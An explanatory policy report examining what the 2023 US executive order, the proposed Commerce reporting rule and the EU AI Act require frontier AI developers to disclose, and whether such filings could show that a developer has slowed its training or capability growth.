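# What frontier AI reporting laws require developers to disclose, and whether it could show that one has slowed

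## What it means for a developer to slow, and what a filing would have to show

Frontier AI reporting laws require companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models to report on that work to a government or the public. Three sets of such rules have appeared since 2023: a US executive order that is no longer in force, the European Union's AI Act, and California's frontier transparency law, SB 53. A developer is a company that trains these models (the EU AI Act uses the word "provider"). The models are called frontier models, a term California's law limits to those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A filing is anything a rule requires a developer to submit or publish, from a short notice to a long safety document.

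Governments wrote these rules to manage safety and security risks, not to prove that a developer had slowed down, so a rule can serve its purpose well without showing how fast a company is moving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the practices that developers use against such risks, including testing for dangerous capabilities and reporting incidents, and notes that a few legal regimes have begun to require some of them.

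OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August 2026 (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*), and Anthropic disclosed a training delay of its own in November (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Also in November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits and stop at each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to go on. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, offering to work on shared measures. A company that holds back under such a scheme will want to know whether its rivals are doing the same, and filings that the law already requires would be an easy place to look.

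### How developers make a frontier model

Development begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of data. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, regards pretraining as the source of the model's intelligence and most other methods as ways of harnessing it. Researchers track progress in pretraining with pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Lower loss is better, and perplexity is the same quantity in another form. A training run is one continuous effort from the start to a finished set of weights (the numbers that make up the model). The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, reports that outside estimates put the largest runs at three to four months.

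The next stage is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks well. Kaplan explains that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. This training doesn't affect the pretraining loss, but the gains can be large. The Japanese news site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives Anthropic's figures for three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. Their pretraining loss was nearly the same, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent improvements across the field have come more from work after pretraining, and from extra computation at the time of use, than from model size alone.

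OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, whether or not the public ever gets it. This stage matters a good deal for pace because it includes work on the next model. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research and development used about 12% of its AI research and development compute in the week of 13–20 July 2026, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

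Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication. Engineers use the similar abbreviation FLOPS for operations per second. A developer with 10,000 chips that each sustain 10^15 operations per second can perform 10^19 operations per second in total, so it needs 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to reach 10^26 FLOP. With 40,000 of the same chips, it needs 29 days. Someone who knows only the total therefore can't work out when the run took place or how long it lasted.

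Training compute also doesn't show how good a model is. Developers differ in algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability they get from a given amount of compute, and that efficiency changes over time. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says compute tracks frontier progress less closely than outsiders expect because much of the recent gain came from better algorithms, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). This complicates any law with a reporting threshold, an amount of training compute above which developers must report.

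### Four meanings of slowing

In the simplest sense, a developer slows when it begins its next large training run later than planned. Anthropic's delay was of this kind. In the announcement, which StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the company put off pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

A developer might instead slow by devoting a smaller share of its compute to capability research, as Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. In their example accounts, capability research takes 66% of compute at a developer that is not pacing itself. At one that is, it takes 20%, and 51% goes to customers. They count any work that makes models more capable as capability research, even if it also helps safety, and they concede that the category is hard to define crisply. Comparable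 figures from real companies are scarce. EconoTimes puts safety work at about 6% of Anthropic's compute in that July week, but that is a share of research and development compute alone, whereas Dean and Larsen divide up all of a developer's compute.

A developer can also slow the rate at which its models improve. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asks developers to raise the capabilities of their models more slowly so that work on risks can keep up. The relevant measure is the capability of the company's best model, released or not. Most people who worry about speed probably have this sense in mind, and it is the hardest to measure. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability, unlike temperature, has no scale with equal steps. A ten-point rise in a benchmark score may reflect a large advance the first time and a trivial one the second. Existing tests are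 also becoming less useful, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Finally, a developer can finish a model and wait before releasing it or using it internally. These two waits have very different effects, because a developer may already be using an unreleased model to build its successor. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that includes speed limits on internal use. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.

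A developer can do any one of these without the others. Suppose a company with 100,000 chips planned to start a large pretraining run on 40,000 of them on 20 November. It postpones the run by six weeks, to 1 January, and meanwhile uses the 40,000 chips for reinforcement learning on its current model and experiments with training methods. The share of compute that goes to capability research does not change, the best internal model keeps improving (perhaps faster than planned, because of the extra chips), and the company's researchers begin using the new model the day it is ready. A competitor might instead start its run on schedule and then keep the finished model from its researchers for 60 days.

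Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much the senses of "slow" differ in effect. Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while research continues postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate. If the developer instead waits 14 days before letting each new model assist AI research, and does so throughout the period in which AI takes over that research, the median delay is about two weeks for the full automation of AI research and about four weeks for the automation of nearly all white-collar work. Waits of 60 to 90 days raise these medians to about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively.

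These figures come from a model with wide distributions, and the comparison is between a single delay and a recurring wait, so the exact numbers deserve only moderate trust. The gap between six calendar weeks and a few days of capability is still too wide to ignore. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland don't necessarily disagree, because Amodei is talking about a company's position relative to its competitors and Lifland about when dangerous systems exist.

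Improvement can also slow without anyone deciding that it should, because research gets stuck or large training runs fail. A promise to slow is about what a developer intends, and a rival who sees the developer's progress flatten learns something about its pace but very little about its intentions.

### Slower than what?

All four senses of slowing need a baseline. A training run is late only relative to its planned date, and developers keep their plans private. A waiting period counts as a slowdown only if it is longer than the testing the developer would have done anyway. A smaller share of compute for capability research may not be a slowdown if total compute has grown. If a company cuts that share from 66% to 20% while its total compute grows 3.3-fold, it still uses as much compute for capability research as before.

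Whether a developer's improvement has slowed can depend on the baseline. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined figures that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If OpenAI now halved its rate, it would have slowed sharply compared with 2026, but it would still be improving about three and a half times as fast as in the earlier period.

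Short windows pose another difficulty. gw suggests a mundane cause for the jump: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and the accumulated research then came to fruition in a single model around March 2026. gw offers this as the hypothesis to beat, not as established fact. If it is right, a lower rate in 2027 might only mean that the backlog had run out.

Comparing a developer with the industry trend is no more reliable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in data running to the end of 2025 that the best score on its index of many benchmarks had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. But developers did not all speed up together. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that its author has kept adding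 to, points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. So for much of 2025, Anthropic could have looked slow compared with the industry even if it was keeping to its own earlier trend.

AP (2026) reported on an outside analysis that found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the company cut that pace by a third, it would still be moving a third faster than in 2025. Amodei more or less concedes this in calling for a slowdown, saying "Progress will still seem fast."

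### How much a filing should change a reader's mind

Once someone has settled on a sense of slowing and a baseline, the value of a filing comes down to one number, the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of seeing the filing if the developer has slowed, divided by the probability of seeing it if the developer has not:

likelihood ratio = P(filing | slowed) / P(filing | not slowed)

Bayes' rule then gives the new odds, which are the old odds multiplied by the ratio.

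Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival has slowed. The rival then submits a filing that 60% of developers would submit if they had slowed and 20% would submit if they had not, a likelihood ratio of 3. Of 100 such rivals, 20 have slowed and 12 of them submit the filing, while 80 have not slowed and 16 of them submit it. Since 12 of the 28 rivals that submit it have slowed, the probability rises to 43%. If both groups were equally likely to submit the filing, the ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 20%, however long and detailed the document.

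The absence of a filing can also be evidence. In the same example, 8 of the 20 and 64 of the 80 submit nothing, so a reader who sees no filing should lower their estimate to 8 in 72, or 11%. This works only if the reader has some idea of how often each kind of developer would file.

Most of the difficulty is in the ratio's denominator, the probability of seeing the same evidence if the developer has not slowed. A long gap between two models is quite likely if a developer has slowed, but also quite likely if chips arrived late, a run failed, or the company kept its newest model for internal use. Each of these alternatives pulls the ratio back towards 1. Two independent filings with a ratio of 3 each would raise a reader's probability that the developer has slowed from 20% to 69%, but a filing that repeats a company's blog post adds almost nothing for someone who has read the post. The ratio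 also depends on what "slowing" means. Proof that a run began six weeks late could be strong evidence of a later start but, if Lifland's estimate is roughly right, hardly any evidence of slower improvement.

### Five questions to put to every rule

1. Which quantity does it ask for? The total training compute of a model is the same whether the run began in November or in January, so a rule that asks only for the total cannot reveal a later start. Precision matters as well. If developers may round to the nearest power of ten, a run of 10^26 FLOP and one of twice that size produce the same entry.

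2. Does it cover one model or the whole company? The share of compute that goes to capability research is a fact about a company. Documents on individual models do not add up to it, because they leave out experiments that led nowhere, service to customers and idle chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* accordingly treats the allocation of compute as a measure in its own right, alongside AI's share of research and the oversight of AI agents.

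3. Does it come before or after the event? With advance notice of a training run, a reader could compare the planned date with the real one. A document that appears at release describes choices from months earlier, by which time a rival has had to decide on its own pace without it. Dean and Larsen imagine a disclosure every two weeks.

4. Who reads it? A confidential filing may change a regulator's estimate a great deal and leave a competitor's where it was. Even outsiders with good access run into this. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators studied the company's pace from the inside and could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company's stated aim was to keep back information that could speed up other developers. That motive will not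 go away, since the details that best reveal a developer's pace are often the ones its competitors could use.

5. Who checks it? Dean and Larsen want a third-party auditor, and they warn that even their own basic method would not hold up against a company determined to cheat. The likelihood ratio shows what is at stake. Suppose that a developer that has not slowed would, one time in four, file a false report that it has. The bottom of the fraction is then at least 25% and the top can never exceed 100%, so the ratio cannot be higher than 4. A reader who began at 20% can get to 50% and no further. If an auditor brings false reports down to one in twenty, the limit on the ratio rises to 20, and the same reader could reach 83%.

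## The 2023 US executive order: reports on training runs and computing clusters

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring AI developers to report on their work, including training they had planned but not begun. Developers answered one compulsory survey in January 2024, and that September the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the survey quarterly. The rule would also have required a company that stopped training very large models to tell the government so every quarter for nearly two years. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had adopted the rule.

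### What section 4.2 required

The order required reports from companies that were developing, or had shown an intent to develop, what it called dual-use foundation models. These are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) that perform well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health.

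Such a company had to report any current or planned activity to train, develop or produce one of these models, and the physical and digital security around the training. It also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, how it protected them, and the results of red-teaming, which is structured testing to find a system's flaws and dangerous abilities. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to include any results on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, on influencing real or virtual events, and on whether the model could replicate itself.

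The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. A cluster is a group of machines networked closely enough to work on one task. The requirement applied to cloud companies with no models of their own as well as to developers.

The order left the thresholds to the Secretary but set interim ones. The reporting requirements applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences. They also applied to computing clusters housed in a single data centre, with network links of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second.

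Most of these items concern safety and security, but two bear directly on a developer's pace. Reports on planned training would let a reader compare what the developer intended with what it later did, and reports on clusters show how much computing power it has.

### Why the order relied on a Korean War statute

A US agency can normally issue regulations only under powers that Congress has granted. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War to secure military supplies and has widened several times since (Bullock, 2024, *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*). Section 705 of the Act lets the President collect information by regulation or subpoena, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. Earlier delegations had given that power to the Commerce Department and, within it, to the Bureau of Industry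 and Security, which also runs US export controls. The Act defines national defence broadly, to include energy production, space, homeland security and critical infrastructure.

This legal basis determined the official purpose of the reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), argues that military suppliers will need to build these models into their products to stay competitive. The government would therefore need to know how many companies were developing them, how reliable and secure the models were, and whether it should act to stimulate development. The last purpose fits poorly with verifying a slowdown. If several companies had reported no plans for large training runs, the Bureau might have taken it as a sign that the industry needed encouragement.

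### The survey of January 2024

The Bureau sent its mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline, to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, models of the relevant kind. Three days later, Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that the new duty was about to begin.

One survey can record a company's plans, but a second survey is needed to find out whether the company kept to them. The January answers could have served as a baseline, and the proposed rule treated them as one by requiring a company that had answered in full to report only additions, updates and changes afterwards.

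### The proposed rule's thresholds

The Bureau published its proposal on 11 September 2024 and took comments until 11 October. The proposal kept the order's two main thresholds, 10^26 and 10^20, but changed some of the conditions attached to them.

| | Executive order, interim thresholds | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | A training run using more than 10^26 operations |
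| Biological models | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster network | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster location | One data centre | No such condition |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second |

The change from a model to a training run could have mattered a good deal. The proposal defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and it named reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example. This definition rules out the argument that only pretraining counts, but it does not explain how to add up the stages. If a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the model's total of 1.2 × 10^26 would have crossed the order's threshold. Under the proposal, it would have done so only if the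 two stages counted as one run, and a developer could reasonably argue that they were one run or two.

The proposal was more precise about how to count operations and measure speed. A chip often multiplies two numbers and adds a third in a single step, and the proposal counted this as two operations so that companies could not halve their totals by counting it as one. It also required cluster speeds to exclude the gains from sparsity, a technique that raises a chip's advertised speed by skipping zeros. A cluster would need 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, to reach the reporting threshold.

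The cluster reports would have given the Bureau some idea of a developer's total compute, which is the baseline for judging any change in the share that goes to capability research. But the record would have been incomplete. A developer with four clusters of 8 × 10^19 operations per second each, joined by slower links, would not have had to report any of them, even though their combined capacity was more than three times the reporting threshold. The order also left unclear whether a company that rents a cluster comes "into possession" of it.

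The duty applied to US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the training threshold.

### From a quarterly notice to a set of answers

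Notices were due by email on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. Each had to cover "applicable activities", meaning any training run above 10^26 operations and any acquisition or development of a computing cluster above the reporting threshold. According to the explanatory part of the proposal, notices were to include activities from the quarter just ended and those planned for the next six months. A notice due on 15 April would have listed everything planned up to 15 October.

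Under the proposal, the notice only had to identify the activity, not give a start date, an expected finish or a planned amount of compute. The Bureau would reply to each notice with questions, and could ask for those details then. It had to ask about the order's main subjects (training activities, weights and their security, red-teaming results, and other matters of safety or national security) and could ask about anything else. In Bullock's view, this would have given the Bureau very broad and flexible ways to gather information.

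A company had 30 calendar days to answer the Bureau's questions. If the Bureau found a notice or an answer incomplete, the company had 14 days to resubmit, and this could happen more than once. The company had seven days to answer clarifying questions, with extensions on request. The Bureau had no deadline. If it sent its questions on the day the notice arrived, and then needed one resubmission and one clarification, it would have had all the answers 51 days after the notice.

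Bullock describes the burden on companies as an email or two every few months. But the Bureau estimated that new respondents would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on reporting, an average of at least 333 hours each if there were no more than 15 of them. That estimate suggests the Bureau expected to ask detailed questions.

These questions could have covered most of what someone would want to know about a developer's pace. The Bureau of Industry and Security could have asked when a training run was due to start, whether the date had moved and why. Under its existing survey regulations, an answer that gave only aggregate figures when the question called for specific ones would have been inadequate. But officials might not have asked about schedules. When the Bureau announced the proposal, it listed its concerns as safety, reliability, resistance to cyberattack, and misuse by foreign adversaries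 or non-state actors, none of which requires a record of how training schedules change.

### How a whole run fits between two notices

Consider a developer whose cluster sits exactly at the 10^20 line. Real training never reaches a cluster's theoretical maximum, partly because chips wait for data and for one another. If the run achieves 40% of the maximum, the time it needs to reach the reporting threshold is

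10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days.

The quarterly dates are 90 to 92 days apart. If the developer starts on 16 April, the day after a notice is due, it finishes on about 15 May, two months before the next notice is due on 15 July. In the 91 days between the April and July notices, the same cluster could perform 3.1 × 10^26 operations, enough for three such runs back to back. A cluster five times as fast would finish each run in less than six days.

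The six-month look-ahead was supposed to deal with this, and it largely would have for a developer that plans well in advance, because the April notice would already have listed the run. Even so, the company would have had until 15 May to answer the Bureau's first questions, and the training would have been over by then. If the developer had instead decided on the run on 20 April, the Bureau would have first heard of it in July, because the proposal did not require developers to report changes of plan between the quarterly dates.

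Postponements would have been hard to see because the window was so wide. Suppose a developer's April notice lists one run, which it intends to start in August, and in June the developer postpones the start until November. The July notice looks ahead to 15 January, so it also lists one run. The two notices would look the same, and only a question about dates would reveal the delay. A delay of a few weeks, of the kind Anthropic announced in 2026, could easily have made no difference to the notices.

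### Affirming that nothing had happened

The requirement closest to a statement of slowing was the "affirmation of no applicable activities". After a quarter in which a company reported applicable activities, it had to send the Bureau this affirmation for any of the next seven quarters in which it had none. After seven affirmations in a row, it could stop filing until it had something to report again. A developer that completed a large run in March 2025 and then stopped would have reported the run that April and sent quarterly affirmations from 15 July 2025 to 15 January 2027.

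A document of this kind is useful as evidence because it covers the whole company's past and planned activity, and an official can hold the company to it. Most usefully, it requires a company to state when it is not doing something. If companies had to report only activity, silence could mean that a company had stopped, overlooked the deadline, or decided not to comply. A required affirmation distinguishes the first case from the other two.

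An affirmation would also have marked a substantial pause. One sent on 15 July would have covered the quarter that began on 1 April and plans up to 15 January, so a company that sent it and kept to its plans would have gone nine and a half months without a run above the reporting threshold. A developer that was only between two runs would rarely have qualified.

Such an affirmation is stronger evidence of a slowdown if developers at full speed rarely send one. If 90% of developers that have given up large runs would send an affirmation in a given quarter, but only 5% of those carrying on as usual would, the likelihood ratio is 18. A reader who started with a 20% probability that a developer had given up large runs would move to 82%. But if many developers can keep improving their models with runs below 10^26 operations, so that 40% of those carrying on as usual also have nothing to report,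 the ratio falls to 2.25 and the reader moves only to 36%.

The gap between those two results is the main weakness of the affirmation. In 91 days, the cluster in the earlier example could complete three runs of 9.9 × 10^25 operations, which would together take up almost all of its time. The company could truthfully affirm that it had no applicable activities if it had acquired no new cluster and planned neither a new cluster nor a larger run. Its researchers could meanwhile be using an unreleased model to build the next one, since internal use was not an applicable activity. Nor did a company have to explain why it had nothing to report, so one that was short of money or chips would have sent the same email as one that had decided to slow down.

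The Bureau would have sent its detailed questions only after a company gave notice of applicable activities. A company that affirmed that it had none would not have received them, so the Bureau would have learned least about the companies that reported no such activities. It could perhaps have surveyed them separately under its general powers, but the quarterly process did not provide for this.

The proposal was also inconsistent about what companies would be affirming. Its legal text refers to the absence of applicable activities, while the explanatory part describes a company affirming that it has "no additions, updates, or changes" since its last report. A developer that had told the Bureau in April about a long training run, and was still carrying it out as planned in July, would have had no changes to report despite its ongoing activity. The legal text would have prevailed in a final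 rule, and its version would be the better model for a similar duty today.

### Confidentiality and penalties

The quarterly reports would have gone to the Bureau of Industry and Security in Washington, which would not normally have shared them. The regulations it gives survey recipients treat every answer as confidential. The under secretary who heads the Bureau may release an answer only after deciding that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of the national defence. Anyone who wilfully breaks this rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

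A developer would therefore not have known whether a competitor had sent a notice or an affirmation. At most 15 companies were involved, so even a published count might have revealed what some of them had sent. The proposal described the information as extremely sensitive and included a request for advice on how to collect and store it.

A company that wanted to show it had stopped could presumably have published its own affirmation, since the confidentiality rules appear to bind the government and not the company. The affirmation would have been somewhat stronger evidence than a blog post, because a person who deliberately filed a false one could have been prosecuted. But only companies with reassuring filings would have had a reason to publish them.

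If anyone refused to answer, the Bureau could issue a subpoena and then ask a federal court to enforce it. Wilful failure to comply carried the same maximum penalties as a leak, a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The prison term was probably the stronger deterrent, because it threatened the employee responsible for the filing, while the fine was trivial for a company that could afford a run of 10^26 operations.

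Deterrence also depends on the chance of getting caught. Section 705 lets the government inspect books and premises and take testimony under oath, so the Bureau had the legal means to check an affirmation. But the proposal set out no programme of audits, and its deadlines for corrections applied to incomplete filings, not false ones. Plans would have been particularly hard to check, because the Bureau's standard notice to survey recipients describes any forecasts it requests as speculative, and a developer that affirmed in April and started a large run in May could say it had changed its mind.

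### Objections to the proposal

The main legal objection was that the order stretched the Defense Production Act too far. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, argued in its comment that the Act is an emergency statute and that the government should not use it outside emergencies for purposes with no direct link to defence production. Bullock recalls a similar warning from 1992, when President George H. W. Bush, after signing a renewal of the Act, said that using section 705 in peacetime to collect industrial data would intrude on the people who own and work in American businesses. Precedent was also an issue, because the Bureau had mostly used section 705 for surveys that led to a single study of an industry, as it did for artificial intelligence in 1994, whereas the proposal had no end date.

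Bullock replies that section 705 does not require surveys to be occasional, and that the Act's definition of national defence plainly extends beyond weapons. Presidents of both parties have used other parts of the Act for civilian ends, including supplying natural gas to California during its 2000–2001 energy crisis. Bullock thinks critics could fairly call the reporting rule bad policy but would struggle to show that it was unlawful. This seems right as a reading of the statute, but the law is not settled, because the proposal never became a final rule that a court could review.

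According to Bullock, none of the leading AI developers that commented objected to compulsory reporting as such. Anthropic asked for notices twice a year instead of four times, more time to answer questions, changes to some definitions, and secure handling of the answers. These are ordinary requests, but less frequent notices would have made it harder to follow the company's pace. In the six months between notices, a cluster at the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second could complete six training runs of 10^26 operations each at 40% of its maximum speed.

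OpenAI asked the Bureau to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security, and to use it solely to ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable and effective AI. Standard questions might have helped to reveal a slowdown, since officials could have compared one quarter's answers with the next. But under the proposed limit on use, officials who wanted to check whether a developer was keeping a promise to slow down would first have had to argue that this counted as verifying safe AI.

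The think tank IAPS, in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, recommended a voluntary channel through which individual employees and third parties could report to the Bureau. Its aim was to bring more people into the reporting process generally. The channel would also have partly made up for the lack of audits, because many engineers would know if an affirmation about a run on 100,000 chips was false.

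### What became of the rule

At the end of October 2024, Bullock thought the Bureau would probably soon adopt some version of the proposal unless the next administration scrapped it. The next administration revoked the executive order on its first day. Months later, the Bureau's spring 2025 agenda, included in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), still listed the AI reporting rule at the final rule stage. An agenda entry commits an agency to very little, and this one may have been a leftover.

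The rule would have become section 702.7 of the federal commerce regulations, but on 20 July 2026 the relevant part of the government's online edition, eCFR's *Title 15*, ended at section 702.6. The only known reports under section 4.2 are therefore the answers to the January 2024 survey.

Revoking the order did not repeal section 705, so in principle the Bureau could send AI developers another compulsory survey. It still studies other industries, and in November 2026 Newsroom America carried an announcement of a survey of about 500 manufacturing organisations on 3D printing and related methods. But Congress has to renew the power regularly. Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) explains that Congress had extended the Act to 30 September 2026, and section 705 is not among the few provisions exempt from expiry. EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense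 Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026) describes a presidential memorandum that relied on the Act after that date, on 22 October. A quarterly reporting duty based on the Act would always depend on the next extension, so it is poorly suited to keeping a record of developers' pace over several years.

### What the federal government can learn now

Federal policy has since moved from reports on training to government access before release. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let the government examine certain new models for 30 days before they go to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), agencies are to choose these "covered frontier models" through a classified process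 that tests each model's ability to carry out cyber operations. The order did not define the term but gave agencies until 1 August to do so.

One advantage over the 2023 approach is that a developer cannot avoid this test by training with slightly less than 10^26 operations, because the test concerns what a model can do. The government may also learn a lot about the models of companies that take part. The Congressional Research Service expects that these companies could face more probing questions about architecture, training data and red-teaming.

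Early access is weak evidence of pace, though, because officials see a model when its developer is preparing to share it, which may be months after training finished. If a company submits one model in March and the next in September, its development may have slowed, or it may have finished the second model in June and used it internally all summer. A company that submits nothing may have no new model, may have one with modest cyber abilities, or may have declined to take part. The Congressional Research Service lists refusal by major developers among the possible gaps in coverage.

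It is debatable how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the result amounts to licensing. If developers now feel unable to refuse, the absence of a submission is now somewhat better evidence that no new release is close, but only officials can use that evidence. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reported that the administration was keeping the details to itself. None of the bills before Congress that would make such evaluations compulsory has become law.

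The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has separately sought information from AI companies. According to CBS News, the agency was investigating possible violations by Anthropic and OpenAI and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026).

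Unlike the June order, these demands are compulsory, and internal documents can show dates and decisions that no company would put in a press release. The FTC's authority over unfair or deceptive practices might conceivably cover a company that announced a pause and secretly kept training, if the agency could show that the announcement had misled consumers. But the FTC reportedly requested documents about incidents and safeguards, not training schedules. An investigation also gathers documents once, after the event, so it does not produce the regular filings that would show a change of pace.

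## The EU AI Act: model documentation, compute notices and safety reports

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers must keep a technical file on each model, give some information to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of its training data. If a model takes more than 10^25 operations to train, its developer must also notify the European Commission and manage what the Act calls systemic risks. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises compliance with these duties and has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

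Some of these disclosures come closer to measuring pace than anything the US government collected. A developer may have to send its notice before training starts, and the AI Office can ask for training compute to two significant figures. But each document covers a single model, and the standard entries don't include the date a training run began.

### The technical file and what others receive

Article 53 of the Act applies to every developer of a general-purpose model. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) classes a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines.

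The technical file is the most detailed of the three documents that Article 53 requires. Under the AI Act's *Annex XI*, its contents include the model's architecture, number of parameters, release date, training methods and data. The file also covers the computing resources used, the training time and the energy consumed. For a model in the systemic-risk class, the developer adds evaluation results and, where applicable, an account of its adversarial testing. The developer keeps the file and shows it to the AI Office or national authorities only on request.

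Companies that build products on the model receive a shorter set of facts under the AI Act's *Annex XII*, including permitted uses, input and output formats, the licence, and the type of training data. The annex does not list compute or training time, so a company that builds on two successive models learns each one's release date and approximate size, but not how much work went into it.

The training-data summary is the only one of the three that the developer must publish. *Europe's AI Act gets real* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI is publishing these summaries to comply with the Act. The summaries describe the material a model learned from, which is useful to copyright holders but reveals little about a developer's schedule.

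### The Model Documentation Form

Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Its transparency chapter comes with a standard version of the technical file, the *Model Documentation Form*, which specifies how precise each entry must be and who may see it. The entries that bear most on pace are these:

- **Training compute.** The AI Office can see this to at least two significant figures, such as 2.4 × 10^25 operations. National authorities see only the order of magnitude, such as 10^25.
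- **Training time.** For the AI Office, the developer gives the duration in days and in hardware days (one chip working for one day), both to at least one significant figure. National authorities see one of four bands: less than one month, one to three months, three to six months, or more than six.
- **Energy.** Both can see this in megawatt-hours, to at least two significant figures.
- **Release dates.** The AI Office, national authorities and companies that build on the model can all see when it first came out anywhere and when it entered the EU market.

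The developer must also describe what period it counted as training time. One developer might count only pretraining while another also includes reinforcement learning, so readers need to check this description before comparing two forms.

The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires signatories to have this information ready when they place a model on the market, update the documentation as the model changes, and keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the release. In principle, those old versions could show the AI Office how a model's training compute grew from one update to the next.

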